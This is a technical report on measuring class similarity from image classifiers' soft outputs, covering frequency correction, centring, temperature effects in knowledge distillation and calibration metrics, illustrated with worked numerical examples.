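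*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) tested whether class means could replace individual soft outputs as training labels, since sending one mean per class takes far less data than sending one soft output per picture. Training on the means was no better than training on ordinary labels, and adding random variation that matched the spread within each class didn't help. Unlike real deviations from the mean, random ones don't depend on what is in the picture, so this experiment can't show whether real deviations would have helped. It does suggest that class means alone leave out much of what makes soft outputs useful.

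### Correcting for class frequency

A network tends to give more probability to classes that were common in its training data. Bayes' theorem shows by how much. If π_j is the share of training pictures that belong to class j, then

ln [p(j|x) / p(k|x)] = ln [p(x|j) / p(x|k)] + ln (π_j / π_k)

The left side is the log-odds between the two classes, which a classifier estimates. The first term on the right measures how much more typical the picture is of class j than of class k, and the second depends only on how common the classes are. For this reason, *ClassSim* (Arino and Kikuta, 2018) had to assume equal class frequencies to derive a similarity measure from classification errors.

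Class frequencies in the training data can change which wrong class gets the higher probability. Suppose that on a picture of a fox, the network's log-probabilities are −3 for "dog" and −4 for "cat", which makes "dog" 2.7 times as probable as "cat". If the training data had ten times as many dogs as cats, we correct for this by subtracting ln 10, or about 2.3, from the value for "dog". The result is −5.3, which is below the value for "cat", so with class frequencies removed, "cat" is favoured by a factor of about 3.7.

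*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* describes a similar adjustment for networks that specialise in a few easily confused classes. Half of each specialist's training pictures came from its own classes, far more than their natural share, and all the other classes shared a single "dustbin" output. After training, Hinton and his co-authors corrected for this oversampling by adding the logarithm of the oversampling factor to the dustbin's logit.

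The correction is exact only if the network's probabilities match the true frequencies of the labels given the picture. It also can't fix every effect of a class being rare, because a network that has seen few cats may have learned poor features for recognising them. The correction makes little or no difference on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, which have equal or nearly equal numbers of pictures per class. For predicting which mistakes a network will make, it is better to leave the frequencies in, as long as the new data have the same class frequencies as the training data.

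### Classes that attract probability from everywhere

Some classes get a high probability on pictures of almost every other class, even when all classes are equally common. In a table, such a class appears as a bright vertical stripe. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* shows these stripes in tables of mistakes from early in training. A high entry in a striped column is weak evidence that those two classes are similar.

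Centring a table of mean log-probabilities removes these general tendencies. It subtracts from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adds the mean of the whole table. The invented numbers below cover three true classes and three wrong classes, chosen so that no true class appears in the columns.

| True class | dog | van | carton | dog, centred | van, centred | carton, centred |
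|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox | −6 | −10 | −5 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| lorry | −9 | −5 | −4 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| spoon | −6 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before centring, "carton" has the highest value in every row. Afterwards its column is zero, because the network confuses all three kinds of picture with cartons to the same degree. The links between foxes and dogs and between lorries and vans remain. The network also gives these wrong classes more probability for pictures of spoons than for pictures of foxes, and subtracting the row means removes this other irrelevant difference.

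Centring a full table, including the target classes, leaves

(w_j − w̄) · (μ_t − μ̄)

where w̄ and μ̄ are the averages of the class weight vectors and of the mean representations over all classes. The biases have disappeared. So has the effect of class frequency, to the extent that it adds the same amount to a whole column, which means that a centred table needs no separate frequency correction. In practice researchers often leave out the target classes, because their values are so much larger than the rest, and the formula then holds only approximately.

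Centred values depend on which classes are in the table, so they cannot be compared between tables with different classes. For example, adding 50 dog breeds raises the mean of the "wolf" column, which lowers the centred value for foxes and wolves even if the network's outputs on foxes stay the same.

### Making the table symmetric

The entry for cats in the "dog" column usually differs from the entry for dogs in the "cat" column. In the VGG16 confusion matrix, the network took 76 of 1,000 cats for dogs and 57 of 1,000 dogs for cats. Most clustering methods need a single number for each pair, and the simplest solution is to average the two directions:

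S_tj = (M_tj + M_jt) / 2

Arino and Kikuta's ClassSim does this with error rates, which would give 0.0665 for cats and dogs here. They tested it on 11,803 pictures in 16 categories from a web image search. It ranked "buildings" as the category most similar to "city", whereas an older method based on simple features such as colour ranked "ocean" first.

Averaging the two directions removes real asymmetries along with accidental ones. A gap of 76 to 57 could easily be due to chance, but a consistent difference in a table of soft outputs might show that one class is broader than the other, or that one receives extra probability on inputs from every class. It is therefore better to correct for frequency and centre the table before averaging.

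Huang and colleagues got a symmetric table in another way. For each ImageNet class, they averaged the network's logits over the class's validation pictures to get a profile of 1,000 numbers, and then correlated each pair of profiles. In AlexNet, toy poodles and miniature poodles had a correlation of 0.99, while snails and fur coats had the lowest, −0.62. By this measure, two classes are similar if their pictures tend to get high logits for the same classes, even if the network never confuses the two. The average correlation was 0.21. Some of that may come from outputs that are high for all pictures, because correlation subtracts each profile's mean but not each output's mean across classes.

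### Finding groups without labels

All these tables require the true class of each picture. Hinton and his colleagues avoided this when they needed groups of confusable classes for their specialist networks. They worked with JFT, an internal Google collection of 100 million labelled pictures in 15,000 classes. They calculated the covariance between the probabilities of every two classes over many pictures:

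C_jk = mean of (p_j · p_k) − (mean of p_j) · (mean of p_k)

This is high when the network tends to give probability to both classes on the same pictures, and it uses only the network's outputs. They then applied a version of K-means to the columns of this table, so that classes with similar columns ended up in the same group. The paper lists parts of three groups:

- tea party, Easter, bridal shower, baby shower, Easter Bunny
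- bridge, cable-stayed bridge, suspension bridge, viaduct, chimney
- Toyota Corolla E100, Opel Signum, Opel Astra, Mazda Familia

The groups make sense, apart perhaps from the chimney, and several other clustering algorithms gave similar results. But three examples are little evidence about 15,000 classes, and the paper doesn't measure how well the groups describe similarity.

The method works only if the network splits its probability between classes fairly often. If it always gave one class a probability of 1, the product p_j · p_k would always be zero and the covariance would reflect only how often the network chose each class. This was probably not a problem on JFT, where the original network had an accuracy of 25%. On MNIST, a few ambiguous digits would determine nearly all of the table.

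Computing the covariance without labels also mixes the two parts of the soft output that Adelöw and colleagues separate, the class mean and each picture's deviation from it. The covariance over all pictures is the covariance of the class means plus the average covariance of the deviations within each class. Two classes can therefore have a high covariance because a third class generally resembles both, or because a few pictures of that class do.

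### DarkSight: a map of individual pictures

DarkSight, the method that Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps individual pictures instead of averaging them. It gives each picture a position on a plane and each class a centre on the same plane. A simple formula then has to recover the picture's soft output from its position alone. In their experiments, the formula amounts to

P(k | y) ∝ a_k · (1 + d_k² / 2s)^(−2)

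where y is the picture's position, d_k its distance from the centre of class k, a_k a learned weight for that class and s a fixed constant. Training moves the pictures and the centres together until the recovered probabilities are as close as possible to the network's own. Closeness here means the average of the KL divergences in the two directions.

A picture to which the network gives a high probability of being a cat ends up near the centre for "cat", while one with similar probabilities for "cat" and "dog" tends to lie between the two centres. Far from all centres, the ratios between the distances are close to 1, so the formula gives more even probabilities. Pictures that resemble several classes therefore end up at the edges.

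Xu and colleagues made maps for three networks, each with 10,000 pictures the network had not trained on. In the MNIST map, the groups for 4 and 9 were close together, and so were those for 3 and 8. In the CIFAR-10 map, the animals formed one large group and the vehicles another, and this happened in almost every run. The only link between the two was a curve of pictures running from "airplane" to "bird". Along one stretch of it, the probability shifted gradually from one class to the other over 38 pictures. The same network's confusion matrix shows that it mistook airplanes for birds more often than for any other animal. In maps made with t-SNE, the same uncertain pictures were crowded into small areas and the transition was hard to see.

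The map's most probable class matched the network's choice for at least 99.7% of pictures in all three cases, but this doesn't show that the map preserves the wrong-class probabilities. The average divergence is a better test, although it gives little weight to very small probabilities. It was 0.02 for CIFAR-10, 0.07 for MNIST and 0.38 for CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are harder to arrange on a plane. Xu and colleagues also found that neighbouring groups were sometimes not easy to confuse, and that some easily confused classes were not neighbours. Only groups that touched directly, such as "bird" and "airplane", tended to be confusable in every case.

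The map can also pick out unusual pictures that would be missed by entropy, a common measure of uncertainty based on how spread out the probabilities are. Suppose one picture gets 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", and another gets 0.95 for "cat" and 0.03 for "airplane", with the remaining probability spread in the same way. Both outputs have the same entropy, but a cat that looks slightly like an airplane is much stranger, and DarkSight can place it in a sparser part of the map. When Xu and colleagues left pictures in sparse areas unclassified, the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were generally more accurate on the remaining pictures than when they used t-SNE maps to choose which pictures to leave out.

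## What does temperature change, and what does it leave alone?

Temperature cannot change the order of the classes for a single picture, but it can change which wrong class comes first in a table of class similarities. This can happen even with the same network, because the table averages over many pictures.

### One picture

Dividing every logit by T also divides the logarithm of every probability ratio by T:

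ln(p_j / p_k) = (z_j − z_k) / T

Changing the temperature T doesn't change the order of the classes, since T is positive, but it does change the ratios between their probabilities. If "cat" has ten times the probability of "cow" at T = 1, it has only 1.8 times the probability at T = 4 and 1.3 times at T = 10. The ratio therefore depends on the temperature as well as the network.

T = 1 isn't a neutral setting for comparing two networks, either. Doubling all the weights and biases in the last layer and then doubling T gives exactly the same outputs, so a network with large logits at T = 1 behaves like one with smaller logits at a lower temperature. The ratios between the logit gaps don't depend on T. In the four-class example, where a dog photograph has logits of 8 for "dog", 5 for "cat", 3 for "cow" and 0 for "car", the gap between "cat" and "cow" is two-thirds of the gap between "cow" and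 "car" at every temperature.

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) sets out the formal properties of temperature. One is that the outputs at any temperature can be computed without the logits, by raising each probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. This fails for probabilities so small that the software has rounded them to zero. Another is that a higher T makes the output for one picture more even by almost any reasonable measure, not just entropy. For every convex function φ, such as the square, the sum of φ(p_j) over the classes never increases as T rises.

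They also consider replacing the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed list of numbers. They prove that if this leaves the top class unchanged for all logits, it has the same effect as changing the temperature. The correction for class frequency in the previous section subtracts a different number from each class's log-probability, so it can change the order of the classes, and no choice of T can replace it.

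### Two kinds of spread

The wrong-class distribution q is an ordinary softmax with the target left out, so the same properties hold. As the temperature T falls towards zero, the probability of the wrong class with the highest logit approaches 1. As T rises, the probability of every wrong class approaches 1/(N − 1), where N is the number of classes.

The raw probabilities of the wrong classes behave differently, because each one equals (1 − p_t)·q_j. If the network classifies the picture correctly, 1 − p_t shrinks to zero as T falls, so all the wrong classes get almost no probability. At high T, they all get almost the same probability. The differences between them therefore vanish at both extremes, as in the dog photograph example (spread here means standard deviation).

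| T | Total on wrong classes | Spread of raw probabilities | Wrong-class distribution: cat, cow, car | Spread of wrong-class distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 | 0.386 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 0.075 | 0.59, 0.30, 0.11 | 0.196 |
| 10 | 0.642 | 0.043 | 0.41, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.066 |
| 100 | 0.740 | 0.005 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.007 |

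The third column is the product of the second and the last. Li, Fan and colleagues state this relation in terms of variances in *Asymmetric Temperature Scaling Makes Larger Networks Teach Well Again*. As T rises, the total probability on wrong classes grows while the spread of the wrong-class distribution shrinks. In their experiments, the product first rose and then fell.

Their illustration also shows why raw probabilities can mislead. A network gives the target a logit of 9 and four wrong classes logits of −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 and −1. At T = 4, the most and least probable wrong classes get probabilities of 0.073 and 0.060. A second network has the same wrong-class logits but gives the target 12, which lowers the two probabilities to 0.040 and 0.033. A third gives the target 9 again but halves the wrong-class logits, and the probabilities are 0.074 and 0.067. The gap between the two probabilities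 is 0.013 in the first network and 0.007 in both of the others. In the second network, the gap is smaller only because the network is surer of the target, and the wrong-class probabilities keep the same ratios to one another as in the first. The gap is smaller in the third because that network distinguishes less between the wrong classes.

*Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, a follow-up mainly about network size, tested seven temperatures between 1 and 8 to find which one spreads out the raw wrong-class probabilities most for each CIFAR-100 training picture. The spread was largest at a temperature of 4 for about 31% of the pictures, at 5 for 27% and at 3 for 22%. This gives some support to the common practice of distilling at a temperature of about 4.

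The temperature at which the spread is largest depends partly on how sure the network is of the right answer, so it isn't necessarily the temperature that shows similarity most accurately. For the dog photograph, the spread is largest at a T of about 3.1. If the logit for "dog" were 6 instead of 8, and the logits for "cat", "cow" and "car" stayed the same, the spread would be largest at about 1.6.

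### Very high temperatures

When T is large compared with all the logits, exp(z/T) is close to 1 + z/T. Putting this into the softmax gives

p_j ≈ (1 + z_j/T) / (N + Σ_k z_k/T) ≈ 1/N + (z_j − z̄) / (N·T)

where z̄ is the mean of the picture's N logits. Each probability is then 1/N plus a small amount proportional to the centred logit, z_j − z̄. For the dog photograph, the mean logit is 4, so at T = 100 the formula gives "cat" 0.25 + 1/400 = 0.2525. The exact value is 0.2524. At T = 10 the formula gives 0.275 and the exact value is 0.265, so 10 is not yet a high temperature for these logits.

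An output that looks uniform can therefore still preserve all the differences between the logits, on a smaller scale. *A Unified Revisit of Temperature in Classification-Based Knowledge Distillation* (Frank and Davis, 2026) tested whether a student can use such small differences. At T = 10, the highest probability in the teachers' average outputs was less than 0.01 above the others, and the lowest-ranked classes differed by less than 0.0001. With 100 classes, a difference of 0.0001 corresponds to a logit gap of about 0.1, or a probability ratio of 1.1 at T = 1. Frank and Davis also trained students on outputs that were equally even overall but gave every wrong class the same probability. These students were less accurate, so the small differences did contain usable information.

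The earlier argument that distillation at a very high T comes close to matching logits assumed that the logits of both networks average zero for each picture. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, dropped this assumption. With the usual factor of T² in the loss, the gradient on the student's logit z_j approaches

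[(z_j − z̄) − (v_j − v̄)] / N

where v_j is the teacher's logit and v̄ the teacher's mean. The student learns the teacher's centred logits, and nothing fixes their overall level. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, the teacher's logits did sum to almost zero, but the student's sum moved further from zero as T rose. As T approaches zero, the gradient depends only on whether the two networks choose the same class, and the student learns nothing about the other classes.

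### Averages over many pictures

A class-similarity matrix made of mean probabilities has the same two limits. At a temperature near zero, the classifier gives each picture's top class a probability of 1, so the matrix becomes the confusion matrix. At a very high temperature, each entry is 1/N plus a multiple of the mean centred logit, so each row has the same order as in a matrix of mean log-probabilities. The previous section showed that these two matrices can rank classes differently. Where they do, some entries must change order as the temperature rises.

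Two invented pictures show this. In both, the target class is the same and has a logit of 0, and the only wrong classes are A and B.

| | Logit of A | Logit of B | A at T = 1 | B at T = 1 | A at T = 10 | B at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | −2 | −6 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.346 | 0.232 |
| Picture 2 | −10 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.186 | 0.307 |
| Mean | −6 | −5.5 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 0.266 | 0.270 |

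At T = 1, the mean probability of A is 13 times that of B, but at T = 10, the mean for B is slightly higher. The two means switch order just below T = 8, even though A has a higher probability than B in picture 1 and a lower one in picture 2 at every temperature.

At T = 1, the network gives the wrong classes 18 times as much total probability for picture 1 as for picture 2, so the mean depends almost entirely on picture 1. At T = 10, the totals are 0.58 and 0.49, so both pictures affect the mean substantially, and the preference is stronger for picture 2 (a logit gap of 5, against 4).

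The drawback of a high temperature is that very low logits start to matter. Suppose the logit of A in picture 2 were −15 instead of −10. At T = 1, the mean probability of A would fall by about 0.00002. At T = 10, it would fall from 0.266 to 0.234, and B's narrow lead would become a clear one. Training barely constrains logits this low, so the difference between −10 and −15 could be noise. Raising T keeps a few uncertain pictures from dominating the table, but it also gives more weight to the noise in each picture's lowest logits, and no value of T avoids both problems.

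Averaging wrong-class distributions instead of raw probabilities gives every picture the same total weight. In this example it puts B ahead at all temperatures, though only by 0.506 to 0.494 at T = 1. In other cases, the order can still change with temperature. For example, if the logit of A minus the logit of B is 10, −3 and −3 for three pictures, B has the higher mean at T = 1 (0.64), because nearly all of each picture's weight goes to the class with the higher logit. At T = 10, the sizes of the logit differences matter more, and A has the higher mean (0.53).

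Raising the temperature makes each output more even, but it can also make the average over several pictures less even, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. Suppose a network has only two classes, and the first class's logit is 5 higher than the second's on one picture and 1 lower on another. At a temperature near zero, the mean output is 0.5 for each class. At T = 1 it is 0.63 and 0.37, which is less even, and at very high temperatures it returns to 0.5 each.

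On real images, the same temperature can leave some outputs concentrated on a few classes and make others nearly uniform. Luong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Informative Soft-Label Temperature for Knowledge Distillation*, measured the entropy of teachers' soft outputs at a fixed temperature. On CIFAR-100 it ranged from below 2.0, about what an even split between seven classes would give, to 4.5, just under the maximum of 4.6. On ImageNet it reached 6.8, out of a possible 6.9.

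They solve this by giving each picture its own temperature, proportional to its largest logit. On ImageNet, this brought most of the entropies to between 5.75 and 6.5. In a similarity table, it would make the pictures' influence more equal, but it would also divide each picture's log-ratios by a different number, shrinking the preferences most where the network is most confident. The table would have no single temperature, and its entries would be hard to compare with those in other studies.

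### Why the best temperature for a student doesn't settle the matter

In the MNIST experiments of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, described earlier, the best temperature for distillation depended partly on the student, and was lower for one with only 30 units per layer. The temperature at which a student learns best may therefore not be the one at which the teacher's similarities are clearest.

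Later experiments on photographs don't show the same relation between a student's size and its best temperature. Kim and colleagues trained five students on CIFAR-100 using only the teacher's soft outputs. The smallest student's accuracy rose from 72.9% at T = 1 to 74.9% at T = 5 and 75.5% in the high-temperature limit, while the largest student's stayed between 79.7% and 79.9%. Smaller students therefore don't always need lower temperatures, though this doesn't contradict the MNIST result, because a network with 30 units per layer is an extreme case. Kim and colleagues found that low temperatures worked better than matching logits directly when some training labels were wrong, which fits the idea that a full set of logits also passes on noise.

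Frank and Davis tried nine temperatures from 1 to 40, far beyond the usual range. Their teachers had first trained on ImageNet and then briefly on the task itself, and the students trained for up to 1,024 epochs. Accuracy generally rose up to about T = 10 and then levelled off. By contrast, *Beyond Dark Knowledge* reports that accuracy fell steadily between T = 4 and T = 10, though by less than one percentage point in total.

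High temperatures seem to help only when the teacher has learned useful differences between the wrong classes. For teachers trained from scratch on the task, Frank and Davis often got the best results at T = 1. Low temperatures also worked better on a collection of car models. They suspected this was because ImageNet has only broad vehicle classes such as "passenger car", and tested the idea with two collections of bird photographs, each with 52 classes. One used ImageNet's own bird classes, and the other split some of them more finely, for example into "black-billed magpie" and "green magpie". Higher temperatures helped with the first collection and hurt with the second. This would make sense if the teacher's smaller logit differences were informative for familiar classes and mostly noise for unfamiliar ones.

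They also found that longer training on the final task made the teachers' outputs more certain but spread the remaining probability more evenly across the wrong classes. Neural collapse would push the outputs in the same direction. Once differences between the logits are gone, changing the temperature cannot restore them.

The best temperature for a student also depends on how the student is trained. With SGD, a standard training algorithm, Frank and Davis found that low temperatures were better in short runs and high ones in long runs. With AdamW, another common algorithm, temperature mattered much less. The teacher's logits were the same in all these runs, so the temperature that produces the best student may not be the one at which the teacher's outputs best reflect what it has learned.

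### What to report

The safest way to report class similarities is as logits or log-ratios. Averaged over pictures, the log-ratio of classes j and k at temperature T is

(mean of z_j − mean of z_k) / T

so a change of temperature rescales the whole table by one factor and never reorders it. In the two-picture example, the mean log-ratio of A to B is −0.5 at T = 1 and −0.05 at T = 10, and B is ahead both times. Such a table still gives full weight to noisy low logits, so its lowest entries need the same caution as before.

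Researchers who need mean probabilities, for instance to predict how often a network will confuse two classes, should state the temperature T and repeat the analysis at several others, such as 1, 4 and 20. They should do this even if they chose T to make the probabilities match observed frequencies. If "cat" ranks above "cow" at every temperature, the ranking probably doesn't depend on the choice of T. If the order changes, researchers can look at the individual pictures to see whether a few uncertain ones cause the result at low temperatures, or a few extremely low logits cause the result at high ones.

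## Does good calibration make the wrong-class probabilities reliable?

Researchers often choose the temperature T so that a network's probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when it gives its top class a probability of 0.8. The usual test checks only the top class, so a network can pass it however it ranks the wrong classes. Stricter tests cover the wrong classes too, but they compare probabilities with label frequencies, and two classes can look alike even if no example of one is ever labelled as the other.

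### Three grades of calibration

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) distinguishes three grades:

- **Top-class calibration.** Among pictures whose top class has probability c, a share c have that class as their label.
- **Class-wise calibration.** For every class j, among pictures to which the network gives p_j = v, a share v have the label j.
- **Full calibration.** Among pictures with the same soft output p, a share p_j have the label j, for all classes at once.

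*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates full calibration with ten pictures that all get the output (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). One of them should belong to the first class, two to the second and seven to the third.

Full calibration implies the other two grades, but class-wise calibration does not imply full calibration, as *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) points out. The invented network below shows why this matters for wrong classes. It has six possible outputs, all equally common.

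| Output: dog, cat, cow | Label frequencies: dog, cat, cow |
|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.0, 0.3, 0.7 |

The top class is right 70% of the time in every row. The network gives "cat" a probability of 0.2 in the first and last rows, where 10% and 30% of the pictures are cats, so the average is 20%, which matches the prediction. The same holds for every other class and value, so the network is class-wise calibrated. Yet in the first three rows, it ranks the two less probable classes in the wrong order.

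### What the usual calibration error measures

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts pictures into bins by the probability of their top class, often 15 bins, and compares that probability with the accuracy in each bin:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m/n) · |accuracy in bin m − mean top probability in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of pictures in bin m and n is the total. Suppose 800 of 1,000 pictures have a mean top probability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.93, and the other 200 have a mean of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036. The wrong classes' individual probabilities don't appear in the formula, so shuffling them doesn't change the ECE.

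The ECE is an imperfect test even of the top class's probability. Horowitz and Gal (2026) note in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that it depends on the choice of bins, and that overconfidence on some pictures can cancel out underconfidence on others.

By this measure, one temperature corrects most of the error in current image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports tests of networks on ImageNet. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of ConvNeXt, a recent network with 86.2% accuracy, from 0.094 to 0.016, and that of an older vision transformer from 0.038 to 0.021. The older networks tended to be overconfident, as earlier research had found, but the newer ones were underconfident. If ConvNeXt is underconfident at every confidence level, its mean top probability is about 0.77, so on average it gives 23% of its probability to other classes, although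 its top class is wrong for only 14% of pictures. High probability outside the top class can therefore result from how a network was trained rather than from how hard its classes are to tell apart.

Temperature scaling may also fail on other kinds of pictures. On heavily corrupted versions of ImageNet, it raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.018 to 0.034.

Computing the ECE for each class separately would include the wrong classes, but most of their probabilities are too small for ordinary bins to separate. With 15 equal-width bins, the lowest runs from 0 to 0.067. For the elephant picture at the start of this report, 998 of the 1,000 classes fall into that bin, including "African elephant" at 0.061. Full calibration is even harder to test, because few pictures have similar soft outputs. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the number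 of pictures needed for one standard estimate grows exponentially with the number of classes.

### Calibrated at the top, reversed below

Suppose a network gives classes A, B and C the probabilities 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 on a group of pictures, and the true label frequencies in that group are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Its top-class probability is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero. But it makes C four times as probable as B, when the reverse is true.

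No single temperature can repair this, since changing T never changes the order of the classes. Fitting one can even make things worse. The standard method, as Mattei and Loureiro describe it, chooses the T that minimises the average cross-entropy loss on labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. At that temperature, the actual loss equals the loss one would expect if the network's probabilities were correct. The method matches only this one average, which is weak evidence of how the network divides probability among the wrong classes.

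If all the pictures are like those in the example, the fitted T is about 1.12 and the output becomes 0.87, 0.03 and 0.10. The higher temperature lowers the loss on pictures labelled B, a class to which the network had given very little probability. But the top class's probability is now off by 0.03, and C still gets much more probability than B.

### Corrections that can change the order

Richer methods can reverse the order because they treat classes differently. Vector scaling gives every class its own scale and offset:

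z'_j = a_j·z_j + c_j

In the example, adding ln 4, or about 1.39, to the logit of B and subtracting it from the logit of C gives probabilities of exactly 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. But the same offsets apply to every picture, so they multiply the odds of B against C by 16 even on pictures where the network had the two in the right order.

Matrix scaling also lets each new logit depend on all the old ones:

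z'_j = Σ_k M_jk·z_k + c_j

It could, for instance, raise B only when A's logit is high. Dirichlet calibration applies the same formula to the logarithms of the probabilities and penalises large offsets and large links between classes.

There are theoretical reasons to expect a single temperature to be too simple. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) derives the ideal correction for a simple linear classifier when the data in each class follow a normal distribution. If the spread has the same shape in every class, matrix scaling is enough. Otherwise the ideal correction also needs squares and products of the logits.

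Matrix scaling is hard to fit well because it has N(N + 1) values for N classes, which is 110 for ten classes, 10,100 for 100 and about a million for ImageNet. With few labelled pictures, it fits noise in the sample. The paper's own method, structured matrix scaling, first fits a single temperature and then penalises departures from it, more strongly when there are fewer pictures.

A table of class similarities made after such a correction no longer describes quite the same network. The original logits are z_k = w_k · h + b_k, so matrix scaling of the logits gives

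z'_j = (Σ_k M_jk·w_k) · h + (Σ_k M_jk·b_k + c_j)

The result is an ordinary last layer with new weights, applied to the same representation h. The new weight vector for "cat" may contain part of the old one for "wolf", and the labels of the held-out pictures determined how much. If the corrected table shows cats and wolves as more similar, that added similarity may not have been present in the original network.

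Simpler corrections distort the learned similarities less. In a centred table of mean log-probabilities, offsets cancel out, as biases do, and a temperature rescales all the entries equally. Class-specific scales and links between classes can change the entries relative to one another. The corrected probabilities are better for predicting how often new pictures will be labelled B or C, but claims about what the original network learned should rest on its own outputs.

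### Measurements below the top class

The Brier score can indirectly test the whole soft output. For one picture, the score is the sum, over all classes, of the squared difference between the class's probability and its correct value, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) used it in *CalArena* to compare correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. They argue that a correction applied to finished outputs cannot make a network better at telling pictures apart, so any improvement in the score must come from better calibration. The table gives averages over 20 experiments with image networks.

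| Correction | Reduction in Brier score | Reduction in ECE | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 0.041 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Vector scaling | 0.048 | 0.085 | +0.6 |
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.052 | 0.089 | +0.8 |
| Plain matrix scaling | −0.101 | −0.042 | −4.4 |

A single temperature does about as well as the best method on ECE. Structured matrix scaling improves on it by about a quarter on the Brier score, so a single temperature leaves errors that differ between classes. Accuracy also rises, so some of the extra gain comes from changes in the top class, and the table doesn't show how much comes from improvements among the wrong classes. Plain matrix scaling made the results much worse, as one would expect if it overfits.

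On ImageNet, scaling with one temperature reduced the Brier score by 0.0032, and a penalised form of vector scaling reduced it by 0.0033. The small difference could mean that ImageNet networks have few errors specific to particular classes, but most such errors would barely change the Brier score anyway. Swapping the probabilities of B and C in the earlier example adds 0.0072 to the expected score, while swapping those of two classes with true frequencies of 0.001 and 0.00001 adds only about 0.000002. Most wrong-class probabilities on ImageNet are below 0.001, so these results provide almost no evidence about whether their order is correct.

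The best temperature changes when it is fitted to many people's labels for each picture instead of one label. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared three ResNets with CIFAR10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test picture. The temperature that best matched these labels was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one fitted on ordinary labels, but using it improved the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, found a larger gap for a ResNet-50 on the same pictures, where the two best temperatures were 2.03 and 3.18.

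Tao and his co-authors also built an artificial problem in which 30% of the labels for one group of examples disagree with the majority. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels cut the ECE against those labels from 3.3% to 1.1%, but raised the ECE against the full set of labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. So whether a network counts as well calibrated can depend on whose labels one uses. Both studies change only the temperature in these comparisons, so neither tests the order of the wrong classes.

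A class-similarity matrix offers a simple check of its own. Add up the probability that a fully calibrated network gives to class j on pictures labelled t. Among pictures with the same soft output, a share p_t have the label t, and each of them contributes p_j, so the group's contribution is proportional to p_t·p_j. This product is the same if t and j change places. When all N classes are equally common, the matrix of mean probabilities must therefore be symmetric:

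M_tj = M_jt = N × mean of (p_t·p_j)

The six-output network from earlier fails this test, even though it is class-wise calibrated. Its mean probability for "cat" is 0.285 on pictures labelled "dog", but its mean probability for "dog" is 0.175 on pictures labelled "cat". Full calibration would make both 0.23. The test requires only class averages, which must include the misclassified pictures. A difference larger than chance would explain is evidence of miscalibration, but a symmetric matrix doesn't prove that the network is fully calibrated.

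### Label frequencies are not likeness

Even full calibration would not make wrong-class probabilities a reliable guide to similarity. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 picture a probability of 0.1 for every class is fully calibrated, because each class makes up a tenth of the pictures, but its outputs contain no information about similarity.

A fully calibrated network can also miss differences between pictures. Suppose half the pictures in a group have label frequencies of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 for three classes, and the other half have 0.9, 0 and 0.1. A network that gives all of them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 is fully calibrated on this group, because calibration only compares averages over pictures with the same output. Yet, judging by the labels, each picture resembles only one of the wrong classes.

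Conversely, a network's outputs can be miscalibrated but informative. Suppose a network gives "car" 0.95, "garbage truck" 0.049 and "carrot" 0.001 on clear photographs of BMWs. It is underconfident, because the label is always "car", but its ranking of "garbage truck" above "carrot" is still informative.

Fitting a temperature T to these photographs would remove the probability on both wrong classes. Mattei and Loureiro show that when a network makes no mistakes on the pictures used for fitting, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. In the limit, the ranking of the wrong classes remains in the logits but is lost from the calibrated output.

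Now suppose a second network gives "carrot" 0.049 and "garbage truck" 0.001. On these photographs it has the same ECE, Brier score and cross-entropy loss as the first. No measure based only on the labels can show which network ranks the two wrong classes more sensibly, because neither class ever appears as a label. That requires other evidence about which things are alike.

### The amount of probability on wrong classes

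Calibration is more useful for judging the total probability outside the top class. If the top class is calibrated, the average of that total equals the network's error rate. But the total is very sensitive to temperature, as *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (Khandale, 2026) shows for tasks with two classes.

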